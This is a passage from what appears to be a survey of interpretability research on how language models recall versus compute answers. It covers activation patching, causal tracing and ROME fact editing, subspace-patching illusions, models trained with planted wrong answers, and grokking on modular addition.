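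Written reasoning could also act as a backup. A model might normally reach 144 before it writes anything, and after the ablation reach it only through its written steps. Its success would show that the steps can produce the answer, but they could still have been a rationalization in the intact model. Researchers can look for backups by measuring how each later layer's contribution changes after an ablation, as McGrath's team did, or by removing several parts together. But the more they remove, the less they can learn from the damaged model's behaviour about how the intact one reached its answer.

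## Activation patching and the search for where facts are stored

Activation patching is less destructive than ablation. A researcher runs the model on two inputs and overwrites some of the activations in one run with the matching activations from the other. Resample ablation is a crude version of this, because it picks the other input at random. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, the researcher knows what information the swap changes, and the rest of the model keeps working normally. Researchers used activation patching to develop a popular account of where language models store facts, then argued at length about what that account can be used for.

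### Copying an activation from one run to another

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the parts that supply the answer, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" (the clean prompt) and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted prompt), which leads to "Paris".
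3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of a single MLP block at one position, with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards "Rome", then repeat for other parts of the model.

For the measurement, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference. Logits are the token scores that softmax turns into probabilities, so here the logit difference is the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". To compare results across prompts, researchers normalize it:

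$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch. The score is then

$$\frac{2.5 - (-2.0)}{4.0 - (-2.0)} = \frac{4.5}{6.0} = 0.75$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. Several parts can each score 0.75 when patched alone, for instance because a later one passes on what an earlier one supplied, so the 0.75 doesn't mean this part holds three quarters of the fact.

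A patch can also get a positive score by damaging the model's computation. If it left the model with no preference between the two cities, the logit difference would be 0 and the score would be 2/6, or 0.33, even though the patch had restored no information about the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's logit separately. Probabilities avoid this problem but distort the size of effects, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the type of corruption could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

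### Restoring an answer and breaking one

The procedure above copies clean activations into a corrupted run. If this restores the answer, the copied activations were sufficient in that setting. Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run. If this breaks the answer, the clean activations they replaced were necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by outputting "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron stops the circuit from producing "Prize". But if the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring the head doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, while restoring the neuron does, because its clean activation already reflects the earlier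 steps.

When either of two parts is enough to produce the answer, breaking only one has no effect because the other acts as a backup, while restoring either one recovers the answer.

The neuron's perfect score shows why a high score is not enough to identify a stored fact. A patch late in the model, like a probe that reads the answer, can succeed just because the activation carries the finished result, whether the model recalled it or computed it.

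### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching can only detect parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" finds parts that process the landmark. Comparing it with an Italian prompt about the Colosseum finds parts that respond to the language, but misses those that retrieve the city. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" finds parts that select which property of the Colosseum to output.

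The choice of prompts matters even more for the arithmetic problem (7 − 4) × 7. If a researcher copies one activation from a run on (8 − 6) × 5 into a run on this problem, the new answer depends on what information the activation carried.

| Information in the copied activation | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| The first number, 8 | (8 − 4) × 7 = 28 |
| The second number, 6 | (7 − 6) × 7 = 7 |
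| The difference, 2 | 2 × 7 = 14 |
| The multiplier, 5 | (7 − 4) × 5 = 15 |
| The final answer, 10 | 10 |

If the model outputs 14, it has combined a difference from one problem with a multiplier from the other. This would be strong evidence that it computes such answers, although it might still look up 2 × 7. An output of 28 is much less informative, because the model could equally well have calculated (8 − 4) × 7 or retrieved the answer to the whole question. An output of 10 is no help, for the same reason as the late-layer patch. If no single patch yields 14, the model may be recalling its answers, or it may spread the difference over several activations that the researcher would have to copy together.

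A less careful choice, such as (9 − 4) × 7, would remove most of the test's value, because the answer would be 35 whether the activation carried the 9, the difference or the final result.

### Knowledge neurons

The search for stored facts began with the idea, introduced earlier, that an MLP block works as a key-value memory. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the individual neurons that express a fact in BERT. They gave the model sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is" with the last word missing and scored each MLP neuron by its contribution to the correct answer:

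$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar w$ is the neuron's actual activation and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. The formula adds up the effect on the probability as the activation rises gradually from zero to $\bar w$. If only that neuron changes, the result is $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the drop in that probability when the neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues then kept only the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, to exclude neurons that responded to grammar or particular words.

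This left about four neurons per fact. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different types shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The first result is partly circular, because the method selects neurons that lower the probability when zeroed. The correct answer also kept about 70% of its probability, on average, without the neurons that supposedly held the fact.

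Dai and colleagues ran a stronger test by trying to rewrite a fact through the neurons linked to it. They altered the neurons' value vectors to favour a different answer, which became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases. The same change to random neurons never worked. The researchers left open whether a model can also use the knowledge in these neurons for reasoning.

### Causal tracing and the ROME editor

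Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched a larger model, GPT-2 XL, with a form of patching called causal tracing. The clean run used a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they kept the prompt and added random noise to the initial vectors for "Space Needle". They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one clean vector from a particular position and layer. The indirect effect of that vector is

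$$\text{IE} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, vector restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name ("Needle", for example) brought back 8.7 points. Restoring vectors in late layers at the prompt's last token also had large effects, as expected, because the model outputs its answer there. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

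Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers recognize the subject and add its stored properties to the stream, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they built an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix in one MLP block. They treated the matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. The key $k_*$ is the block's internal activation at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several contexts. They found the value $v_*$ by searching for a vector that makes the model output the new answer when it replaces the block's output. The edit is

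$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the block now returns the new value for this subject. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change to other memories small.

They evaluated ROME on false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. This table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, both for the edited prompt and for paraphrases of it. It also shows how often the model still gave the correct answer the higher probability for similar subjects.

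| Editing method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (a trained network predicts the edit) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. After ROME's Curie edit, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. After MEND's edit, it described Millikan as a medical scientist. The knowledge-neuron method, which Dai and colleagues had developed for BERT, hardly worked on this model.

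ROME also worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where the tracing effects were largest on average. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. Many researchers accepted the conclusion, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) still says that causal tracing famously pinpointed the main site of factual storage.

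### Three steps in recalling a fact

Tracing finds vectors that carry useful information, but it doesn't show how the information gets from the subject to the answer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this by blocking the last position from attending to selected earlier ones in a few consecutive layers, since only attention heads can move information between positions. The experiments used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

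Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect came in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues combined these results with further tests into an account of recall with three steps:

1. The early MLP blocks add many of the subject's properties at the last token of its name. For "Iron Man", the logit lens finds "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" there.
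2. Attention carries the relation to the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out the right property and copy it to the last position.

To test the first step, they zeroed the early MLP outputs at the subject's last token, which made related words about 88% rarer among the logit lens's top-ranked tokens. Zeroing the attention outputs there made them less than 30% rarer. For the third step, they applied the logit lens to each attention update at the last position. In 68.2% of cases, at least one update had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. So the account describes the usual process in these models, but a sizeable minority of answers don't fit it.

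Attention helps select the answer here as well as deliver it. Before the third step, the correct property ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens the logit lens read at the subject. In 30.2% of the GPT-2 cases that showed this step, an attention head's weights linked the subject directly to the answer. Some factual associations therefore seem to be stored in attention heads, outside the MLP blocks Meng and colleagues had focused on.

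A model recalls even a single fact in stages, which makes it harder to identify computation by looking for intermediate steps. To retrieve "Apple" as the owner of Beats Music, the model first builds up a description of Beats Music. This description is an intermediate state, but it isn't an intermediate result like the 3 in (7 − 4) × 7, because the model still has to look up the owner.

### Good places to edit

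If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, the traced layer should be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues had found this pattern in averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it held for individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited each with ROME at several different layers. Success was the rise in the probability of the new answer as a share of the largest possible rise:

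$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Many facts appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for edits, but editing inside that range still changed them.

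Hase and colleagues also tried to predict the rewrite score across all the layers they edited. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. But ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so the last layer probably accounts for most of the variance, and there was little left for tracing to predict. This ceiling on ROME's scores can't be the full explanation, though, because the result also held with other measures of success, including paraphrases, and with other editing methods.

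Perhaps tracing failed to predict success because inserting a false fact is a different task from restoring a true one. Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks to make editing more like tracing:

- changing the answer to whatever the model output when the subject was noisy
- erasing the correct answer
- making the model more confident in the correct answer
- making the model give the correct answer even when the subject was noisy

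Across all the tasks and four editing methods, adding tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more variance than the choice of layer alone. The relationship was clearest in the task with a noisy subject, which nearly copies the tracing experiment and has little practical use. Even there, using the same good layer for every fact worked better than choosing layers by tracing.

Their suggested explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Since each layer adds to the same stream, an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They think tracing is still useful because it shows where the model carries information about a fact, which is a separate question from where an intervention works best. This reading of the data seems right to me, but it is a problem for earlier research, including that of Dai and Meng, which used successful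 edits to confirm where facts were stored.

Work from 2026 mostly supports that separation, with exceptions. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up research that found the same weak relationship in more models, and selects layers by their gradients instead. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that do not write strictly from left to right. Tracing closely matched the layers where edits worked best in LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98), but much less so in Dream (0.33). The result most favourable to tracing comes from *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), in which the layers and words with stronger tracing effects also produced better edits. Editing methods such as *Moir* (2026) still use tracing to choose layers.

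The traced location can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris traced to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of". It traced to layer 12 when the prompt began "You can find the Eiffel Tower" and to layer 20 when the prompt described the tower as an iconic structure. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar spread for rules in GPT-J. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, and particular instances of it in layers 13 to 15. Tracing a fact with one type of sentence may therefore show how the model handles that type of sentence rather than where it stores the fact.

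### The subspace illusion

As with ablation, researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Let $a$ be the activation in the run they want to change, $a'$ the activation in the other run, and $v$ a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + \big(v^\top a' - v^\top a\big)\,v$$

Subspace patching changes the activation only along a direction $v$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the answer can change as expected even when the model does not use $v$ to represent the information.

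Take an activation with two numbers. The first is 1 for the Colosseum and −1 for the Louvre, but no later part of the model reads it. The second would change the output if it moved, but it is 0 for both landmarks. The model uses neither number to tell the landmarks apart. Now patch the Louvre run along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with the Colosseum run as the source:

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

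The patch changes the second number from 0 to 1, a value it had in neither run, and this changes the output. It does so by using the first number, which differs between the runs, to change the second, which affects the output. The model was not using this route. Copying the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. A direction is therefore suspicious if patching it has a large effect but patching the whole component that contains it has none.

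Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 by optimizing for a direction with the desired effect. They expect these directions to be common inside MLP blocks, where the output matrix maps many directions to zero, and less common in the residual stream. They also showed that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style edit. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a normally unused pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which would help explain the results of Hase and colleagues.

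Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include some of the researchers behind that optimization method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think these directions reflect how networks represent information, and they argue that the test for illusions would also reject good explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checks whether the effect survives. Wu and colleagues apply it to a toy network that turns an input $x$ into the activations $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third activation clearly carries the signal, since patching it from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. When they remove the ignored part of that direction, patching raises the output to only 1.8.

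This counterexample depends on a choice of scale. The remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. When it is rescaled to that length, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the activations and the output is 5 again, so the good direction passes the test.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiments is stronger. In one task, GPT-2 correctly identified which of two people received an object 91.6% of the time. Patching the supposedly misleading directions in MLP blocks produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had measured a shift in the logit difference, which can be large without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues' own success rates are usually around 85%, and they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. The dispute doesn't affect the example with two numbers. Patching along a direction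 can show that the model would respond to a change there, but researchers need other evidence that it relies on that direction in a normal run.

### Editing one fact and checking what follows from it

Knowing exactly where a model stores every fact would not show that it had fetched a particular answer from its stored location. Consider the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" If adding noise to the vector for "Dallas" prevents the model from answering "Austin", restoring the clean vector should bring the answer back. That would happen whether the model first identified Texas or used a stored direct link from Dallas to Austin, because both routes start by identifying Dallas.

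Editing offers a sharper test. A researcher could change the model's weights so that it places Dallas in Ohio, then ask for the capital again. A model that goes through the state should now answer "Columbus", while a model with a direct link should still answer "Austin". Researchers call such consequences of an edit ripple effects, and MQuAKE, a benchmark from 2023, tests for them with questions that depend on several facts. (Patching the state inside the model, without changing any weights, is a related test of two-fact questions.)

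Makelov and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Cohen et al. and Zhong et al., as evidence that editing one fact in a model often does not change other facts that logically depend on it. The edit itself may be flawed, so these failures don't show that the model recalls all those other answers directly.

An edit can make a model output a new fact without enabling it to use that fact in later steps of a computation. ROME searches for a value that makes the model output "Ohio" when asked about Dallas, but the search doesn't require that value to help the model look up Ohio's capital. The edit may also come too late. If the early MLP blocks retrieve a subject's properties, as Geva and colleagues found, then "Ohio" may enter the residual stream after the layers that would have retrieved "Columbus". And if an attention head holds another copy of the old association, editing one MLP block leaves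 that copy in place.

Some edits often fail when the prompt is reworded. Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes succeeded on 99.1% of the edited prompts but only 48.7% of paraphrases. ROME did far better on paraphrases, but Meng and colleagues note that its edits work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. That alone would make the model fail a question that depends on the reversed fact.

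Researchers can check for a poor edit by asking several questions that depend on the same fact. Suppose the edited model correctly updates the governor and largest city of the state containing Dallas, but still gives Austin as the capital. The edit has evidently spread to other dependent answers, so a direct link between Dallas and Austin is a good explanation for the unchanged capital. If none of the dependent answers change, a poor edit is the more likely explanation. Researchers should also repeat the test with another editing method, since different methods have different weaknesses.

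A successful update needs checking too. "Columbus" is better evidence of computation than "Ohio", which could simply be the model repeating the edited answer when asked a related question. But the edit could also have damaged a direct link to Austin while changing the state, forcing the model to compute an answer it used to recall. Asking about properties of Dallas that the edit should not have changed would help detect such damage.

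Researchers could use the same edit to study written reasoning. If the edited model writes that Dallas is in Ohio and then concludes that the capital is Austin, its written step did not determine its answer. If it concludes that the capital is Columbus, the written step may have produced that answer, or the model may have reached it before writing anything.

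## Models trained so that the right verdict is known

Researchers need to evaluate tests for recall and computation on answers whose origin they already know, just as doctors evaluate a blood test on patients whose diagnosis they already know. But ordinary models come with no independent record of how they got an answer, so if an experiment suggests that a model computed 21, there is usually no way to check. Some researchers have therefore trained models with planted memories, so that they know in advance which answers the model must have stored.

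Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, argue that a detector of memorization can be calibrated only with items planted in the training data at random, because otherwise the memorized questions may differ from the rest in other ways, such as difficulty. They used the models of *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which come in pairs. One model in each pair was trained on data with benchmark questions and their answers inserted up to 256 times, and the other on data without them. A simple detector, based on the probability the model assigns to a text, had an AUC of 0.53 for exam questions inserted once, 0.72 for those inserted 16 times and 1.00 for those inserted at least 64 times. A negative result from this detector is therefore almost no evidence against a question having appeared once in the training data.

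Planting can also test knowledge localization. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes two benchmarks by Chang and colleagues, and in one of them the correct location is known. Localization methods found neurons that contributed to memorized text, but removing those neurons often damaged other memories.

But the insertion records show only what went into the training data, not what the model memorized. Since the inserted answers were correct, the model might have computed some of them. Planting a wrong answer removes this ambiguity. If a model answers 3012 + 2473 with 7143, and somebody put that exact error in its training data, it did not get 7143 by adding correctly.

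### Wrong sums and wrong names

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks and gave 5% of the training questions wrong answers. The first task was adding two numbers between 1000 and 4999. Of the 40,000 training sums, 2,000 had a random wrong answer that differed from the correct one in every digit. For 3012 + 2473, the correct answer is 5485 and the planted one is 7143.

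The second task used invented people and questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data contained two separate statements, that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. Drew links the two facts and is called the bridge entity. Of the 6,400 training questions, 320 had a random wrong name as the answer. The addition model had four layers and the two-fact model had eight.

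By the end of training, both models gave the planted answers almost perfectly and answered almost all new questions correctly. The origin of both groups of answers is therefore known. The models must have stored the planted answers and worked out the new ones, at least in the sense of combining digits or facts.

By step 4,000 of its training, the addition model correctly answered nearly all of the 2,000 questions with planted errors, although it had never seen those correct answers. It began to give the planted answers, which it had to memorize, only after step 5,000. The two-fact model followed a similar course, but never got all of these questions right.

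Du and colleagues focused on the first digit of each sum because the rest seemed to depend on it. For instance, when they added a 5 to the end of the prompt "3012+2473=", the fully trained model typically continued with 485, completing a correct answer it had never seen. The text so far can thus determine whether a model recalls or computes what comes next.

### A correct answer inside a model that outputs a wrong one

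They then read the addition model's activations with the logit lens while it answered questions with planted errors. At layer 2, the lens gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the planted first digit about 10% of the time. At layer 3, the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. So when the model recognizes a memorized question, it still does at least some of the addition and then overrides the result.

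The 50% figure at layer 2 may reflect only a partly finished addition. The first digit of the correct answer is the sum of the two first digits, plus 1 if there is a carry, which happens in about half of these sums. A model that had added the 3 and the 2 but had not yet dealt with the carry would be right about half the time. Du and colleagues preferred the logit lens here for a related reason. A linear probe could reach 50% by memorizing which first digit goes with each pair of first digits, whereas the logit lens involves no training.

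A linear probe at layer 5 of the two-fact model picked the correct person for more than 30% of the questions with planted errors, compared with 5% for guessing. The test set had only 64 questions, but the gap is large. Probes could start to read the planted name at layer 4, whereas on new questions they could start to read the correct name at layer 2.

The researchers also trained a larger model on the sums. It had the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B (half a billion parameters) but none of its original training. The correct digit again appeared in earlier layers, and the planted digit replaced it in later ones.

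### Memories that need the intermediate result

A model that has memorized a wrong name as the answer to the question about Adam has no obvious need to use Drew, the bridge entity. To check whether the model uses the bridge entity anyway, Du and colleagues repeatedly projected it out of the residual stream until a probe could identify it less than 10% of the time. As controls, they removed a random direction and the average of the bridge vectors.

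Removing the bridge entity hurt the computed answers most, as expected, but it also made the planted answers substantially less probable, especially when the removal was at layer 2. The models seem to have attached the wrong answers partly to internal states that the computation produces, including the one for Drew.

They also searched for the circuit behind each kind of answer with edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to patching every connection between components. The circuits overlapped heavily, and the one for computed answers was often contained in the one for planted answers. This is weaker evidence than the result of removing the bridge entity, because the addition model's circuit for planted answers used so many connections that it would contain much of almost any other circuit.

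In the two-fact model, one important attention head read the first person's name, two read the first relation and one read the second relation. Du and colleagues disabled these heads by forcing them to attend only to their own position, treating the two that read the first relation as one. This damaged the computed answers badly and the planted ones less.

The addition model had four important heads, all in its first layer:

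| Heads disabled | Effect on computed first digits | Effect on planted first digits |
|---|---|---|
| Those reading the first digit of each number | Large drop | Smaller drop |
| Those reading the second digit of each number | Mild drop | About the same drop as above |

Du and colleagues conclude that a planted answer depends on many clues together, so losing one makes the answer less likely but still possible. If the answer were stored in a lookup table, the model could retrieve it only with exactly the right key. The results in the table fit this explanation. The first digit of a sum depends mostly on two digits, but recognizing 3012 + 2473 among 40,000 questions takes nearly all of its digits. According to Du and colleagues, *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), which planted passages of text in a partly trained model, also found that memories were spread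 over many tokens and built on the model's general language abilities.

### Neurons that make an exception

To see what changed when the addition model memorized the errors, Du and colleagues compared it with a copy saved at step 1,000, which still answered those questions correctly. One question was 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564 but had 6108 as its planted answer. In the early copy, the neuron that mattered most for this memory was active whenever a sum was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. In the final model, this neuron followed much the same pattern, but its activation on this question had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. Without this evidence for 7564, the model could output 6108.

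The researchers call these exceptions "outlier heuristics", where a heuristic is a rough rule that a neuron applies, such as responding to sums in a certain range. Larger models may also add using rules like these. When the researchers replaced the MLP activations in the final model's higher layers with those of the early copy, the planted answers largely disappeared and performance on new sums hardly changed. So the planted answers were stored mostly as small changes to neurons that the model also used for adding.

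### What this means for the other tests

If one of the planted answers had happened to be correct, a researcher would have found it in the activations before the last layer, and removing the bridge entity would have made it less probable. Both results would have suggested computation even though the model was recalling the answer, so neither result rules out recall.

This complicates even the test of replacing the intermediate result 3 in (7 − 4) × 7. Du and colleagues suggest that a model gives a computed result when its recall fails. If a researcher swaps the 3 for a 2 and the model answers 14, the swap may have disrupted a memory of 21, causing the model to give the result of a computation it normally overrides.

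The size of an effect is more informative than its presence. Removing the bridge entity hurt computed answers more than planted ones, so a researcher could check which group an uncertain case more closely resembles. But the published results are averages, and they do not show how often this comparison would be right about a single answer.

They also don't fully fit the definition of recall. A planted name is a stored answer, since no combination of the facts about Adam and Drew would produce it. But the model retrieves it partly through Drew, not only through a direct link from the question to the answer.

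### Memorizing first and computing later

In another well-studied case, the memorized answers are correct. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which only the remainder after division by 113 counts, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. It soon answered all of those correctly and almost none of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

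Nanda and colleagues worked out the final model's procedure in full. It treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds by rotating:

1. For several frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the model turns $a$ into an angle $\theta = w_k a$ and $b$ into an angle $\phi = w_k b$, and represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, $w_k(a+b)$:

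$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\cos\phi + \cos\theta\sin\phi$$

3. It gives every possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately a weighted sum of cosines:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each cosine is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder. At other values of $c$, the cosines of different frequencies tend to cancel out. The model used only five frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and this formula explained 95% of the variation in its scores.

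This is computation by any reasonable definition, but its intermediate results are sines and cosines, so a researcher who probed for digits or carries might have missed them.

The procedure needs only ten directions in the MLP activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing everything except these directions halved the loss on the task. Removing only these directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

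They then used the five frequencies to examine earlier stages of training. The restricted loss is the model's loss when its output scores keep only a constant and the parts that belong to the procedure at those frequencies. The excluded loss is its loss on the training questions when the scores keep everything except those frequencies. A collection of unrelated stored answers has no regular period, so it should be spread over many frequencies and still work without these five, whereas the rotation procedure should fail without them.

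| Epochs | Loss on training questions | Excluded loss | Loss on new questions | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Stays low | Rises | Stays high | Starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Stays low | Levels off | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling |

In the first period, the model memorizes and doesn't need the five frequencies. In the second, removing them increasingly hurts performance on the same training questions, so the model is relying more on the procedure. Its answers to those questions are correct throughout, so nobody could detect the change from the answers alone.

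In the second period, testing the model on new questions gives a misleading result, because the model still fails them even though the falling restricted loss shows that the procedure is forming. Nanda and colleagues attribute the later improvement to weight decay, a part of training that pushes weights towards zero. The procedure works with smaller weights than the memories require, so training gradually removes the memories. A model that fails altered questions may therefore already contain much of the procedure for answering them.

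### Separate neurons and shared neurons

Other researchers have combined modular addition with planted errors. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, gave 35% of the training questions random answers. Their simple two-layer network learned the errors and still answered nearly all new questions correctly. They then sorted its neurons by how closely each one's weights resembled a single wave. If $\tilde w_f$ is the strength of frequency $f$ in a set of weights, the measure is

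$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_f |\tilde w_f|^4}{\left(\sum_f |\tilde w_f|^2\right)^2}$$

This equals 1 when all the strength is at one frequency and $1/n$ when it is spread evenly over $n$ of them.

Removing the neurons with the lowest values first made the network lose the planted errors, while its accuracy on new questions stayed high. Removing those with the highest values first had the opposite effect. This is a double dissociation between recall and computation, and unlike in the earlier examples, the researchers knew which answers were recalled and which were computed. With strong weight decay, the network did not keep the errors and answered those questions correctly.

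Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that the separation was much less clean in networks that used ReLU, a different and more common activation function. Choosing the best neurons improved accuracy on new questions only to a limited extent. Splitting each neuron's weights into their strongest frequency and a remainder worked better. With errors in 80% of the training answers, the full network did badly on new questions, but a network built from the strongest frequencies alone answered them almost perfectly. The remainders kept most of the planted errors.

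Individual neurons in these networks therefore take part in both recall and computation, as they did in Du and colleagues' addition model, so removing whole neurons cannot cleanly separate the two. Splitting the network by frequency can separate them, but only because the researchers already knew what a solution to modular addition looks like, and nobody has a comparable formula for most of what a language model does. The split is also inexact, because the outputs of the two partial networks do not add up to the output of the original.

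### How far planted memories resemble ordinary ones

All of these models are tiny by current standards. Du and colleagues' largest has half a billion parameters, and the networks used for modular addition have one to three layers. Each learned a single artificial task, and most made hundreds or thousands of passes through the same data. Nanda and colleagues point out that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one particular task.

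A more serious limitation is that the planted errors contradict the rule the model is learning, whereas most real memories agree with the rules that apply. To output 7143, the addition model has to suppress 5485. A model that has memorized 12 × 12 = 144 has nothing to suppress, so its recall would not show up as a late switch from one answer to another. A model that recalls the capital of France may have no computation running in the background, because there is nothing to compute.

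Memories that arise in ordinary training look different in some respects from planted ones. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied passages that Pythia, a family of open models, had memorized in ordinary training. They found that the lower layers were the most involved, while Du and colleagues' planted sums appeared mainly in the last layer. Much of the memorization also took place before or while the models learned basic grammar, so it fits neither the pattern in which memories are learned last nor the one in which they are learned first.

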